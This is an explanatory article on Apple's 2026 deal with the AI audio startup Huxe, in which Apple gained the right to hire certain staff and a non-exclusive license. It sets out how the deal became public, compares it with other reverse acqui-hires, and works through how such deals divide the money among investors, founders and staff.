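# Apple's 2026 Hiring and Licensing Deal with Huxe: Its Terms and How It Became Public

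## What was Huxe, and what had happened to it before the deal became known?

Huxe, a startup in the San Francisco Bay Area, made personalized audio with artificial intelligence. In 2026 Apple obtained the right to offer jobs to certain Huxe employees and a non-exclusive license to the startup's intellectual property, which Huxe can still license to others. Apple did not buy the company. The public learned of the deal only in October 2026, from the European Commission's online list of acquisitions that the largest digital platforms must report under the Digital Markets Act, an EU regulation.

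Three employees left Google to start Huxe. About a year and a half later, on May 28, Huxe switched off its app. The first news stories about its deal with Apple appeared more than four months after that.

### The founders

Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes founded Huxe in late 2024. They had worked together on NotebookLM, a Google tool for searching and analyzing one's own notes and documents, which Google has since renamed Gemini Notebook. NotebookLM began in 2023 as a Google Labs experiment code-named Project Tailwind. Martin led the product, Spielman led the design and Hughes was a software engineer, according to XDA Developers' *The minds behind NotebookLM just launched their first tool since leaving Google* (2025), and all three left Google in December 2024. Martin became Huxe's chief executive, according to a profile of the startup by AI Engineer, which runs conferences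 for AI developers.

NotebookLM became famous for one feature, Audio Overviews, which turns a user's document, recording or video into a conversation about its contents between two synthetic podcast hosts. In *Google NotebookLM's Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman on Creating Delightful AI Podcast Hosts*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital credits the feature with the tool's sudden popularity, and Martin and Spielman explain how it works.

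News stories about the Apple deal tend to link Huxe's founders to NotebookLM's AI-generated podcasts. Scott (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team And Licenses Technology*, describes them as developers who had worked on that feature. In Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?*, Steven Johnson, whom Google Labs had approached to help build the tool that became NotebookLM, recalls that another Google team developed the audio but had no product to put it in. The NotebookLM team heard a demonstration and saw a use for it. The founders' distinctive experience therefore probably lay more in turning synthetic conversation into something people wanted to listen to than in the underlying speech technology, a distinction that matters because the deal is partly about hiring.

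### The app

A NotebookLM user uploads sources and asks for audio about them. Huxe applied the same idea to material that the listener did not have to collect. Its app connected to the user's Gmail account and Google Calendar, picked out appointments, events and newsletters, and turned them into a spoken morning briefing. Liberatore, in *The AI app that summarises the day in audio*, describes the result as a story that AI presenters tell about the listener's day. Huxe promised in its App Store description that five minutes would be enough to catch up. In *Can AI curate your perfect daily briefing*, an episode from the technology podcast network TWiT, Martin said that NotebookLM, her old product, was for taking notes and managing documents, while Huxe was for always-on, real-time audio.

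*Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers* (Mendes, 2026) lists the briefing as one of the app's three main functions. The app also generated podcast-style conversations on topics the user chose. Huxe marketed these as "DeepCasts" and gave as example topics a new social app that everyone was discussing and the history of a building one walks past every day. The third function was a set of live audio feeds on subjects such as news or sports, which the app kept updating, much like radio stations. Users could build their own channels from X, Reddit, particular blogs, RSS feeds (automatic lists of a site's new articles) or text they uploaded, and they could choose among several voices.

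Huxe differed from an ordinary podcast mainly in that listeners could interrupt it. A user could say "wait, explain that differently", ask for more technical detail or change the subject, and the audio would change accordingly. To respond this way, the app had to generate at least some of its speech on the spot. The screen also showed background information as the voices mentioned it.

Huxe opened its app to invited users in June 2025 and to everyone, on iPhone and Android, in September 2025. *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026) puts the company's funding at $4.6 million, a small sum for a consumer AI company. A conventional podcast costs the same to make however many people listen, but Huxe made each briefing for one person, so its computing costs must have risen with every user it gained. The app was free to download and use, so Huxe had no subscription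 revenue to cover those costs.

### The closure

Eight months after the public launch, Huxe gave up the product. In a notice to its users dated May 21, 2026, Huxe (2026) announced that it had decided to wind down, that the team was "moving on to new things" and that development would stop. The timetable was short:

- On May 21 Huxe took the app out of Apple's and Google's app stores. Copies that people had already installed went on working for a week.
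- On May 28, at 10 a.m. Pacific time, the service ended and the audio stopped playing.
- On May 29 Huxe was to delete all user data from its systems permanently.

The team thanked its users for their suggestions and for telling friends about the app. It gave no reason for closing and did not mention Apple.

Others have attributed the shutdown to competition. Scott points out that Spotify had unveiled its own AI podcast generation one day before the notice. The startup newsletter Failory adds that Amazon also pushed further into personal AI audio that month. *Turned Into A Feature*, Failory's issue on Huxe, suggests by its title that the startup's whole product had become one more function in an app people already had. This explanation is plausible, because a listener who has Spotify on their phone needs a strong reason to install a second audio app and give it access to their email. But companies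 rarely decide overnight to shut down, so Spotify's announcement is unlikely to have caused the decision by itself. If competition was the reason, Huxe's founders more likely saw it coming for some time, and the cost of running a free service on $4.6 million may have mattered as much.

### Was Apple already in the picture?

The Commission's list dates Apple's deal to June 9, 2026, 19 days after Huxe's closure notice and 12 days after the service ended. Reporters differ on what happened that day. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»*, reports that Apple informed the Commission on June 9, whereas Bergmann reports that Apple concluded the agreement then. In either case, Apple and Huxe had at least planned a specific deal by June 9.

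Scott infers from the short interval that the two companies' talks were well advanced before Huxe wound down. This is plausible. Apple and Huxe had to agree on which employees Apple could approach, what the license covered and what Apple would pay, if anything, and 19 days is a short time to do that without prior contact. People who already know where they are going might also say they are moving on to new things.

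They might also say so without any plans, because founders usually write this when they close a company. A deal of this type can also move quickly. Apple was not taking on Huxe's debts or contracts, so it did not have to examine them first, as the buyer of a whole company would. In the preceding year or so, Apple had made similar deals with other small AI companies, so its lawyers presumably had drafts to work from. A team whose product has just ended also has good reason to answer promptly.

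It seems more likely than not that Apple and Huxe were in contact before May 21, but "well advanced" is a further guess. The dates are even weaker evidence of cause. Huxe may have closed the app because its team was about to go to Apple, or Apple may have stepped in because a good team had suddenly become available. Or Huxe may have spent the spring looking for new investors or a buyer, found neither, and settled for a license and job offers while it shut down. All three explanations fit the dates. The date of Apple's first approach or a founder's account of those weeks would help to decide between them. Küstür (2026) is more careful in *Apple, Huxe'un yapay zekâ teknolojisini lisanslıyor*, calling the timing notable but concluding only that the two events fell close together.

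If Huxe kept to its timetable, it erased its users' data, including anything it had stored from their email and calendars, eleven days before June 9.

### Three ways to obtain a startup's technology

Whichever side moved first, Apple could have gone about the deal in several legal forms, and they leave the buyer with very different things.

The most complete form of acquisition is a share purchase. The buyer acquires the shares from the founders, investors and any other shareholders, and the company continues as the same legal entity under a new owner. It keeps its code, patents and brand, but also its office lease, unpaid bills and any lawsuits that customers or former employees later bring over its past conduct. A careful buyer would consider the risk of such lawsuits closely with a startup whose app went through people's email. The employees keep the same employer, though they can resign.

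In an asset purchase, the buyer acquires only the property it wants from the company itself, for instance the source code and two patents. The owners keep the company, which usually keeps its debts. The parties have to list what changes hands, and some contracts can be transferred only if the other party to them agrees. In the United States, employees do not transfer automatically with the assets, so a buyer who wants them has to hire them separately. Apple did both in 2025 with Pointable, an AI company. Comte (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that Apple had told the Commission it would acquire some of Pointable's assets and hire some of its employees in North America.

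Under a license, the owner keeps the code and the patents but permits someone else to use them. The contract specifies the permitted purposes, the countries, the duration and the price. A software license of this sort often includes a copy of the source code, because engineers get little use from code they cannot read. The company that grants the license keeps its debts and other contracts.

A license's value depends heavily on whether it is exclusive. Under an exclusive license, the owner promises not to give anyone else the same permission and normally stops using the technology itself. If the license is also permanent and covers every use, the owner keeps little beyond legal title, and the deal is close to a sale. Under a non-exclusive license, the owner can keep using the technology and license it to others, including the first licensee's competitors. Apple's license from Huxe is non-exclusive,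 so the license by itself would not stop Huxe from offering the same technology to Spotify.

Companies can also combine the forms in one deal. Apple did so with Animato, a small Californian maker of virtual avatars for video chats and tutoring, in an arrangement it reported to the Commission in January 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* (2026), Apple could make job offers to certain employees, received a non-exclusive license to Animato's intellectual property and, in a small asset purchase, acquired its patent applications outright. If a patent office grants those applications, Apple will be able to stop others from using the inventions, which a non-exclusive license would not have allowed.

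## What did Apple obtain from Huxe, and what did it not obtain?

Huxe gave Apple permission to recruit its staff and use its technology. The evidence for both is a short notice on the European Commission's list. According to Scott, the Apple news site MacRumors was the first to report the notice. Sobotka (2026), in *Apple najmul bývalé vývojáře NotebookLM*, gives its text in Czech translation, while Scott, Rechsteiner and Bergmann paraphrase it.

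### The wording of the notice

In Sobotka's version, Apple Inc. will acquire the right to offer jobs to and hire selected employees of Huxe AI, Inc., along with a non-exclusive license to Huxe's intellectual property. The remaining sentences only describe the two companies. Huxe develops a mobile app that creates personalized audio, and Apple makes phones, computers, tablets and wearables and offers related services.

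The English original probably uses standard wording. MacRumors quotes the English notice on Animato, the avatar company, in which Apple has "the right to make employment offers to and hire certain employees" and receives a non-exclusive license. The Czech text on Huxe closely matches those terms, but the word *vybrané* ("selected") could mislead by suggesting that Apple had already chosen the employees. Rechsteiner and Bergmann both use the German word for "certain", the usual word in Apple's English notices. "Certain employees" could mean people named in the contract or a group that Apple had yet to choose.

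The notice is written in the future tense, so it records what Apple was going to receive. Reporters treat the deal as done. They are probably right, but the notice can't confirm this because it was written in advance.

The notice uses the present tense "develops" for Huxe's app, although Huxe had switched the app off 12 days before June 9. That wording is probably standard in these notices, since Animato's also uses it. If someone drafted the sentence before the closure, it would be weak evidence that Apple and Huxe were already talking by then.

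### What a right to make offers gives Apple

Apple needed a right to offer jobs to Huxe's employees, even though an American company can normally approach another firm's employees without asking. In California, Huxe's home state, most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor are also void.

The obstacles usually come from the deal talks. Before a startup shows its books or code to a larger company, they normally sign a confidentiality agreement, in which the larger company often promises not to recruit the startup's staff for a year or so. Without that promise, Apple could meet a team, decide it liked the engineers better than the product, and hire them without paying the startup. A right to make offers releases the larger company from the promise.

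Permission to hire usually also comes with the startup's cooperation. Huxe could introduce Apple to its employees, explain who had built what, and release people from contractual duties that would interfere with a new job. Whether Huxe agreed to all of this is unknown, but it would have been odd for Apple to negotiate permission without any help.

Apple has the right to hire Huxe's employees but no obligation to, so it could hire the whole team, one engineer or nobody. Huxe cannot transfer its employees to Apple. Apple has to make an offer to each person it wants, and that person decides whether to accept. The notice is evidence only that Apple could begin hiring.

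Apple used firmer language in 2025, when it told the Commission that it would "hire" certain employees of Pointable, an AI company whose assets it was also buying. The sentence Comte quotes doesn't mention a right. Perhaps the Pointable staff had already agreed to come, or perhaps a different lawyer wrote the sentence. The notices are too short for one verb to be strong evidence, but the Huxe wording is compatible with a deal in which nobody had yet agreed to join Apple.

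A deal to hire "certain" employees can matter a great deal to those left out. At Prompt AI, a startup whose app recognized people and pets in home security footage, leaders told the team of 11 that some would join Apple and the others would get a reduced salary while they looked for new roles (iClarified, 2025). A Huxe employee whom Apple did not want may have been in a similar position, except that Huxe had already announced its closure.

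### Has anyone moved?

Evidence that employees have moved to another company usually comes from their own online profiles. The Commission's entry on WhyLabs, a Seattle AI startup, also contained the phrase "will acquire the right", but it did not show whether the startup's staff had joined Apple. Neither Apple nor the WhyLabs executives had answered GeekWire's questions, but GeekWire later found four of the startup's founders and leaders on LinkedIn with jobs at Apple. Alessya Visnjic, the former chief executive, had become an engineering leader, and the others were a principal engineer, a principal designer and a product leader.

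Reporters have published nothing comparable for Huxe. On October 9, Rechsteiner wrote that the notice did not reveal whether anyone had changed jobs. On October 11, Scott wrote that it did not reveal any names or whether anyone had accepted an offer. Bergmann still had no names on November 4. None of the three cites a founder's profile or a comment from Apple about who was joining.

Some coverage goes beyond this evidence. Sobotka writes in his headline that Apple has hired the former NotebookLM developers, but the notice he translates mentions only a right to hire them. Bergmann writes that Apple is getting the people but not the company, then adds that there is no information on who is moving.

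The headline may still turn out to be true. Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes are the obvious people for Apple to hire, since their record at Google is the best-known thing about Huxe. Apple and Huxe also probably would not have negotiated a right to make offers if they expected everyone to refuse, so Apple likely hired at least one person. It is much less certain that all three founders went, or that any particular one did, because founders have more alternatives than most employees, including starting another company.

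### What the license gives Apple, and what Huxe keeps

Apple obtained a license to use Huxe's technology but did not buy it. The summary in AppleInsider's *Huxe's AI tools for creating podcasts from a prompt* (2026) wrongly says that Apple bought the technology, though it is suitably careful about the staff, whom Apple "may also be hiring". Levytam (2026), in *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers*, is more accurate and contrasts the license with an outright acquisition.

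Without a license, Apple would infringe copyright if it copied Huxe's code, and would risk a lawsuit if it used Huxe's confidential methods or any invention Huxe had patented. The license removes those risks for whatever uses the contract covers. Apple might put some of the code into its own products, rewrite it for its own servers, or only read it to see how Huxe solved a problem.

Apple may benefit from the license even if nobody there reads the code. An engineer who built Huxe's interruption feature might, for example, work on a voice assistant at Apple. She would remember how she got the audio to stop, answer a question and resume, and she would probably build something similar. But Huxe owns the code she wrote there, and usually the inventions she made there too. Without a license, Apple would have had to keep her away from the subject she knows best or risk a lawsuit from Huxe. Even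 if Huxe never sued, a company that later bought its intellectual property might.

The license also has limits. Under US law, a company with a non-exclusive license generally cannot sue others who use the technology without permission, and it cannot transfer its license to another company unless the contract allows this. The second limit would matter if Apple wanted to include Huxe's technology in its programming tools for outside app developers. Huxe could license only what it owned. If the app relied on other companies' language models or synthetic voices, as many small startups' products do, Apple would have to replace those parts or make its own deals with the suppliers.

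Huxe still owns its code, its name and any patents. It can sell them, although a buyer would normally have to respect Apple's license. Unless it promised Apple otherwise, Huxe could also release the code as open source, as WhyLabs did with its platform when it shut down. Neither company got the listeners, because the service had already ended.

Huxe kept substantial rights, but they may be worth little in practice because a startup's code is hard to use without the people who wrote it. Much of the reasoning behind a program is missing from its code and is often known only to a few people. They may know, for example, which instructions to the language model produced dull conversations, how long a voice should pause before it answers, and which promising ideas the team tried and dropped. Huxe wrote its app for iPhones, Android phones and Huxe's own service, so Apple would have to adapt the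 code to Apple's systems. The people who wrote the code could do that far faster than anyone new to it. They could also write the next version, and that ability will probably keep its value longer than code from 2025 because AI audio is changing so quickly.

The chance to hire the code's main authors may explain why Apple accepted a non-exclusive license. If Apple hires them, a competitor that licenses the code from Huxe won't get the people who understand it, so Apple gets much of the benefit of exclusivity without paying for it. If everyone refused Apple's offers, Apple would have only a license to a discontinued app's code, which others could also buy.

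### How the terms compare with Apple's other deals

Apple's deals with other small companies show what it could have asked for. MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition*, a running collection of the site's articles, covers several that became public in 2026. Four of them compare with Huxe as follows:

| Company | What it made | Staff | Technology and other property | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxe | App for personalized audio | Right to make offers to and hire certain employees | Non-exclusive license | None |
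| Animato | Virtual avatars for video chats and tutoring | Right to make offers to and hire certain employees | Non-exclusive license, plus ownership of patent applications | None |
| Rabbit 3 Times | Play, an app design tool | Right to hire certain employees | Ownership of certain assets | None |
| invrs.io | Open-source tools for photonics research | The sole employee | Ownership of certain assets | None |
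| PlasmaSolve | Plasma simulation software for manufacturing | Job offers to and hiring of certain employees | Remains in the company, which Apple buys | All |

In the Animato deal, the closest parallel, Apple bought the startup's patent applications and took only a license to the rest. That makes sense if Animato was going to lose its staff, because an application becomes a patent only if its owner pays the fees and answers the patent examiner's objections. The Huxe notice has no clause about buying patent applications. Huxe may have filed none, or Apple may have seen them and not wanted them. Outsiders cannot yet tell which, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and one that Huxe filed at its public launch in September 2025 would not appear until around March 2027.

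Apple's deal with Rabbit 3 Times has much the same staff clause as its deal with Huxe, but a different technology clause. Apple buys certain assets, so the seller can no longer use them or license them to others without Apple's consent. This is a better deal for Apple than a license if the assets include the code of Play, which won an Apple Design Award in 2025. But the phrase "certain assets" can cover almost anything. When Apple made a deal in January 2025 with TrueMeeting, another avatar company, it acquired physical assets as well as technology, according to MacRumors. If Apple bought only a domain name and some equipment from Rabbit 3 Times, it would get less useful technology than it does through its license from Huxe.

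The staff clause in the invrs.io deal covers one person, so it is clear whom Apple wanted. MacRumors (2026) used a LinkedIn profile to identify the employee as Martin Schubert, who founded the company in 2023 to design optical and photonic devices, which control light, using AI. The company's tools were open source, so Apple could presumably have used the code without a deal. Apple therefore probably wanted mainly Schubert himself. The same conclusion is less certain for Huxe, because its code was not public and Apple licensed it.

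PlasmaSolve, a Czech materials science firm, is the only one of the five that Apple bought whole. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring Materials Science Company PlasmaSolve* (2026) opens by reporting a purchase of "certain assets", but the notice it then quotes describes an Apple subsidiary acquiring "the entire issued share capital". 9to5Mac's *Apple’s latest acquisition makes a lot of sense for product roadmap* quotes the same words. The error is serious because a company's debts and contracts come with its shares. It is also a reason for caution when only a reporter's summary is available. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring SigScalr* (2026), about a maker of open-source software for monitoring computer systems, opens with the same stock phrase about assets and employees.

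A hiring clause does not show that Apple left a company with its owners, because Apple has also included such clauses when buying a company's shares. Employees already come with the company in a share purchase, but Apple probably added the clause to the PlasmaSolve deal to move some people from the Czech firm to its own payroll and leave the rest where they were. It did something similar with IC Mask Design, a chip layout company. AppleWorld.Today's *Apple scoops up IC Mask Design for semiconductor improvement* (2026) quotes a notice in which Apple buys all the shares and also hires certain employees. The evidence that Apple left Huxe with its owners is that the Huxe notice contains a license and no purchase of shares or assets.

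### What Apple and Huxe have not disclosed

Much of what would determine the deal's value is missing from the notice:

- The price is unknown, as is whether Apple paid anything beyond salaries to the people it hired.
- Apple has published neither the names of the employees it could approach nor their number. The clause would be equally accurate for the three founders and for two engineers whom nobody outside Huxe has heard of.
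- The license may be permanent or may run for a year. It may cover every Apple product or only internal research. The notice also leaves open whether Apple received the source code and whether it may change it.
- The two permissions may depend on each other. In deals of this kind the larger company often insists that a minimum number of people, or a few key ones, accept its offers before it has to go through with the rest.
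- Apple has not explained what it wants the technology or the people for.

Reporters have only guessed at how Apple might use what it obtained. Scott suggests that Apple could build similar features into its Podcasts app. In 2020 Apple bought Scout FM, an app that assembled podcast stations by topic, much as Huxe later generated live feeds. Bergmann suggests Siri, since audio suits an assistant that people control by voice. Siri seems the better fit for the morning briefing, since Apple already makes the mail and calendar apps on every iPhone.

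Both guesses assume that Apple wanted Huxe's product, but it may just have wanted people who were good at making products. GeekWire describes the WhyLabs founders' new jobs at Apple only as various AI-related roles. MacRumors could not tell what Apple had hired Schubert to work on, even though it knew his field. Former Huxe employees at Apple might likewise work on something unrelated to podcasts or morning briefings.

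## Why is the deal called a reverse acqui-hire, and who gets paid in one?

An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to get a company's staff. The word dates from 2005 and originally meant a deal in which a larger company buys a startup, keeps its engineers and often closes its product. In a reverse acqui-hire, such as Apple's deal with Huxe, the larger company hires the staff directly, licenses the technology and leaves the startup with its owners. This affects who gets paid, because the buyer of a whole company has to pay all its shareholders, while an employer pays only the people it hires.

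### Where the term came from

In 2013 the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky asked why technology companies bought startups to recruit their engineers instead of hiring them directly. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarizes their answer. Founders gained more prestige by selling a startup to a famous company than by quitting to take a job there. They also wanted their investors to get enough money to feel fairly treated, which would help if the founders wanted to raise money again. Tax mattered too, because US law treats money an engineer receives for her shares as a capital gain, which is usually taxed at a lower rate than salary.

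In 2024 several large companies hired a startup's staff and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March, hiring most of its staff, and Amazon did much the same in June with Adept, a startup building AI agents. Three days after the Adept news, Alex Heath of The Verge described the two deals as "essentially reverse acquihires" in an article that newstrendingtech (2024) reposted as *This is Big Tech's playbook for swallowing the AI industry*. The word "essentially" suggests that he was offering readers a new label, though someone may have used the phrase before him. Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, cites his article as an early description of the pattern. By September 2025 S&P Global (2025) was using the term as a heading for Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI.

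The word "reverse" is slightly confusing, since the people and the technology still move from the small company to the large one. It makes most sense as a description of the order of events. In an acqui-hire, the larger company buys the startup to get its people, while in a reverse acqui-hire it hires the people and so gets most of what made the startup worth buying.

Writers have proposed other names for these deals. Hutchinson prefers "pracquisition", because the deal is practically an acquisition, and also lists "pseudo-acquisition" and "HALO", short for "hire and license out". Siegler, a technology writer, uses "hackquisition". *The Acqui-Hire Map*, a table of such deals on a careers site, offers "quasi-merger".

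Most of these names imply that the deal is an acquisition in disguise. Some definitions include the disguise, such as the Federation of American Scientists' description of the reverse acqui-hire as a structure that evades the scrutiny a merger would bring. That is a claim about motive, which may differ between deals. It is a doubtful fit for Huxe, which had raised so little money that merger review was probably not Apple's main worry. A definition based only on form (staff hired, technology licensed, company not bought) is easier to check against a notice.

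MacRumors used a less common term, "structured acqui-hire," for Apple's deal with Animato, an avatar company whose staff Apple could recruit on the same terms as Huxe's. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and "structured" presumably refers to how the two companies assembled the deal from separate rights. Animato's deal was a reverse acqui-hire that also included the sale of its patent applications, so the two terms largely overlap.

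### What reporters called the Huxe deal

The first report, MacRumors' *Apple Signs Hiring and Licensing Deal With AI Podcast Startup Huxe* (2026), had the most accurate headline because it names both things Apple obtained and does not imply a purchase. Rechsteiner's subtitle, which means "talent and license instead of takeover", is nearly as accurate.

Mendes writes that Apple "acqui-hires" Huxe. This is fair if the word covers any deal made mainly for staff, but a reader who knows the original sense will conclude that Apple bought the company. Bergmann's subheading contrasts an acqui-hire with a takeover, although an acqui-hire in the original sense is a takeover. Scott uses "acqui-hires" in his headline and "reverse acqui-hire" in his text. The second term fits the deal best of the established ones.

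Two other descriptions fit poorly. AppleInsider's *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (2026) wrongly calls the deal a purchase, and by June there was no working app to buy. *Apple új AI podcast partnerrel, a Huxe-szal szövetkezik* (2026), from the Hungarian site iTouch.hu, rightly notes that Apple did not take over Huxe but calls the deal a strategic partnership. Partners normally keep working together, but Huxe had stopped developing its product and may have had nothing left to do after handing over whatever the license covered.

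Reporters probably write "buys" so often partly because they find these deals on a Commission web page for acquisitions, which lists hiring deals beside purchases of whole companies. The same thing happened three weeks later with Ascend.io, a Californian maker of data software. Evans (2026), in *Apple acquires Sean Knapp's Ascend.io*, quotes a notice of a deal giving Apple the right to hire certain employees, a non-exclusive license and ownership of certain patents. "Acquires" is slightly more justified there because Apple did obtain the patents, but the quoted terms don't transfer the company.

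### Two larger examples

Google made a deal of this kind in July 2025 with Windsurf, which made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. OpenAI had been planning to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but that plan fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, around 40 people in all, and took a non-exclusive license to the technology. Verdict puts the arrangement at $2.4 billion. Reportedly, about half of that was for Windsurf's shareholders, mainly its investors, and the other half was for pay packages for the people Google hired.

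About 250 employees remained. They still had a product and paying customers, but they had lost their chief executive, and some of the newer employees reportedly stood to get nothing from Google's money. Three days later Cognition, which makes an AI programmer called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its code and brand. This was possible because Google's license was non-exclusive and Windsurf still owned its technology. Cognition promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds.

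Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, was far larger. On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its technology and that founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to Nvidia. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Groq remained a separate company under its former finance chief, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service, which rents out access to its chips.

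According to Axios, about nine in ten Groq employees were expected to join Nvidia, but those who stayed would also receive cash for the shares they had already earned. Groq's shareholders were to get payments based on the $20 billion valuation. This fits poorly with Hutchinson's general view that investors and remaining employees get far less from the license fee than they would from a sale. If the fee is large enough, a reverse acqui-hire can pay shareholders about as well as a sale would.

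Like Google's deal with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq, Apple's deal with Huxe gave a larger company a way to hire a startup's staff and a non-exclusive license. But Windsurf and Groq had working products, and each still had a business afterward. Huxe had already closed its service, so it had no customers to keep and no product for another company to buy, as Cognition bought Windsurf's. The announcements of the earlier deals also named people whom Google and Nvidia hired, and reporters could at least estimate the sums involved. No hires from Huxe have been confirmed, and no fee is known.

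Apple's other small deals look more like Huxe than like Windsurf. Animato's apps disappeared from the App Store, and Ascend.io announced on its website that it was winding down. These deals ended like the original acqui-hire, in which the product closes and the team goes to work on something else. "Reverse acqui-hire" is the right name for the form of the Huxe deal, but Huxe wasn't the kind of thriving competitor that the term brings to mind.

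### Where the money goes

If Apple paid Huxe a license fee, the money went to the company. A startup has to pay its creditors first, such as its landlord, its cloud computing supplier, the tax office and any employees it owes wages. It can then pass what remains to shareholders by paying a dividend, buying back shares, or closing down and distributing everything it has left.

Venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, the right to take a fixed sum before anyone else when the company closes or is sold. Hutchinson gives the standard preference as "1x", meaning that investors get back what they put in. They can usually give up the preference and take their percentage of the total proceeds instead, which they do when that is worth more. Founders and employees generally hold ordinary shares, or options to buy them, and share whatever is left.

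Investors' contracts commonly treat an exclusive license of most of the company's technology as a sale, which triggers the preference, but often do not mention a non-exclusive license. The company might then receive a large fee for a non-exclusive license and keep it in the bank without paying investors. Hutchinson expects investors to add such deals to the contract's definition of a sale. The gap may matter less for Huxe, because the preference applies anyway if the company itself closes after its app.

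The new employer pays the money in a job offer directly to the employee, as salary, a signing bonus and its own shares. The startup never receives it, so its creditors and investors have no claim on it. Large technology companies usually spread the shares over several years, and employees who resign early lose those they have not yet received.

According to Hutchinson, a larger company that mainly wants the people still pays a license fee, rather than just hiring them, to avoid lawsuits. A startup's directors have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, and founders who left for well-paid jobs while the shareholders got nothing would risk a claim that they had breached it. A license fee lets the directors present the deal as an ordinary sale of rights that benefits investors. In the Inflection deal, Microsoft reportedly paid $30 million, on top of the license fee, for a waiver of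 legal claims over the hiring. After Google's deal with Character.AI, staff working on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal that they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed.

This argument is convincing for deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it understates the importance of the license, which also protects the new employer when the engineers work on their old subject again. The size of a fee is therefore weak evidence of how good the technology was.

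Published sums also tend to mix fees with pay. For Amazon's deal with Adept, the newsletter innovest gives a license fee of $330 million, while *The Acqui-Hire Map* gives about $25 million plus hiring bonuses. According to Hutchinson, investors had put $414 million into Adept and got their money back. A $25 million fee could hardly have covered that unless Adept had a great deal of cash left, so the larger figure seems more likely, but it doesn't show how much Amazon paid the people it hired.

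### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the form of a deal changes the payouts. Suppose investors put $5 million into a startup for 25% of its shares. They can take back their $5 million before anyone else is paid or take their 25%, whichever is more. The three founders together hold 60%, two engineers hold 1% each, and the rest of the staff hold 13%. The company has no debts and no cash.

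A larger company is willing to spend $20 million. In a share purchase, the investors' 25% is worth $5 million, which is what they put in, so they get $5 million either way. The other shareholders split the remaining $15 million.

Now suppose the larger company spends the same $20 million on a reverse acqui-hire. It pays an $8 million license fee, which the startup distributes to its shareholders. It spends the other $12 million on pay packages, with $10.5 million going to the founders together and $750,000 to each of the two engineers. It hires nobody else. The investors take their $5 million back first, because a quarter of the fee would be only $2 million. The other shareholders split the remaining $3 million.

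| Who (and share of the company) | Share purchase | Reverse acqui-hire |
|---|---|---|
| Investors (25%) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Three founders, hired (60%) | $12 million | $12.9 million ($2.4 million for shares, $10.5 million in pay) |
| Two engineers, hired (2%) | $400,000 | $1.58 million ($80,000 for shares, $1.5 million in pay) |
| Other staff, not hired (13%) | $2.6 million | $520,000 |
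| Total | $20 million | $20 million |

An employee who holds 1% and does not get a job offer receives $40,000 in the reverse acqui-hire, instead of the $200,000 she would have received in the share purchase. The larger company spends the same amount, the investors get the same amount and the founders do slightly better, so everybody else can easily accept her loss.

The employee could do worse if she had options, as many startup employees do, because she would have to pay to turn them into shares. If that cost $50,000, she would make $150,000 from the share purchase. In the reverse acqui-hire, she would pay $50,000 to receive $40,000, so she would let the options lapse and get nothing.

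Investors in this example have little reason to defend her. If the fee is $5 million or less, they receive all of it and the ordinary shares are worth nothing. If it is between $5 million and $20 million, they get exactly $5 million. Their 25% is worth more than that only if the fee exceeds $20 million. Within the middle range, every dollar that moves from the license fee to the pay packages comes out of the ordinary shares. The founders' shares lose value too, but the founders receive the pay packages.

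The example exaggerates the difference in two ways. In a real share purchase, the buyer would usually reserve some of its budget for pay packages to keep key people, so the shareholders would not get all $20 million. And $12 million in pay, spread over four years of work, is worth less than $12 million in cash, especially to founders who could have earned a good salary elsewhere.

The point about small fees probably applies to Huxe, which had raised $4.6 million. If its investors had the standard preference, they would receive roughly the first $4.6 million of any fee, after debts. Unless Apple paid more than that, the founders and staff would receive nothing for their shares, only what Apple offered them as employees. A founder in that position would have more reason to care about job offers than about the fee.

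### What happened to the staff and investors of Prompt AI

Apple's deal with Prompt AI, a home-camera startup, offers a rare look at the money in a small deal like this. CNBC obtained a recording of an October 9, 2025 staff meeting where Prompt's leaders explained the pending deal, and both Verdict and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly acquiring computer vision startup Prompt AI's team and technology* relay CNBC's account. Apple was to take the engineering team and the technology without buying the whole company. It is unclear whether Apple would own the technology or only license it, so the deal may not be a reverse acqui-hire in the strict sense, but the effect on staff and investors would be similar.

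The leaders said the technology and the app worked but the business model had failed. They planned to close the app, called Seemour, and delete its users' data. Two of Elon Musk's companies, xAI and Neuralink, had also approached Prompt, so Apple had at least some competition for the team.

The leaders encouraged employees who did not join Apple, and whose salaries would be reduced, to apply for open jobs. These jobs were probably at Apple, since CNBC's phrase "open roles at the company" comes just after a mention of Apple, and Prompt was about to close its only major product. Verdict takes them to be jobs at Prompt. Staff were also asked not to mention Apple for the time being, even while they looked for other work, which probably made it hard to explain to interviewers why they were leaving.

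Investors would get some money but "won't be made whole". Prompt had raised $5 million in 2023, so if it had raised nothing else, its investors were going to receive less than that. With a standard liquidation preference, they would take everything available to shareholders, leaving nothing for the ordinary shares. An employee who spent two years at Prompt and did not get an offer from Apple would then have received a reduced salary for a while and nothing for her equity. CNBC's account does not cover employees' shares, so this assumes Prompt had the usual terms.

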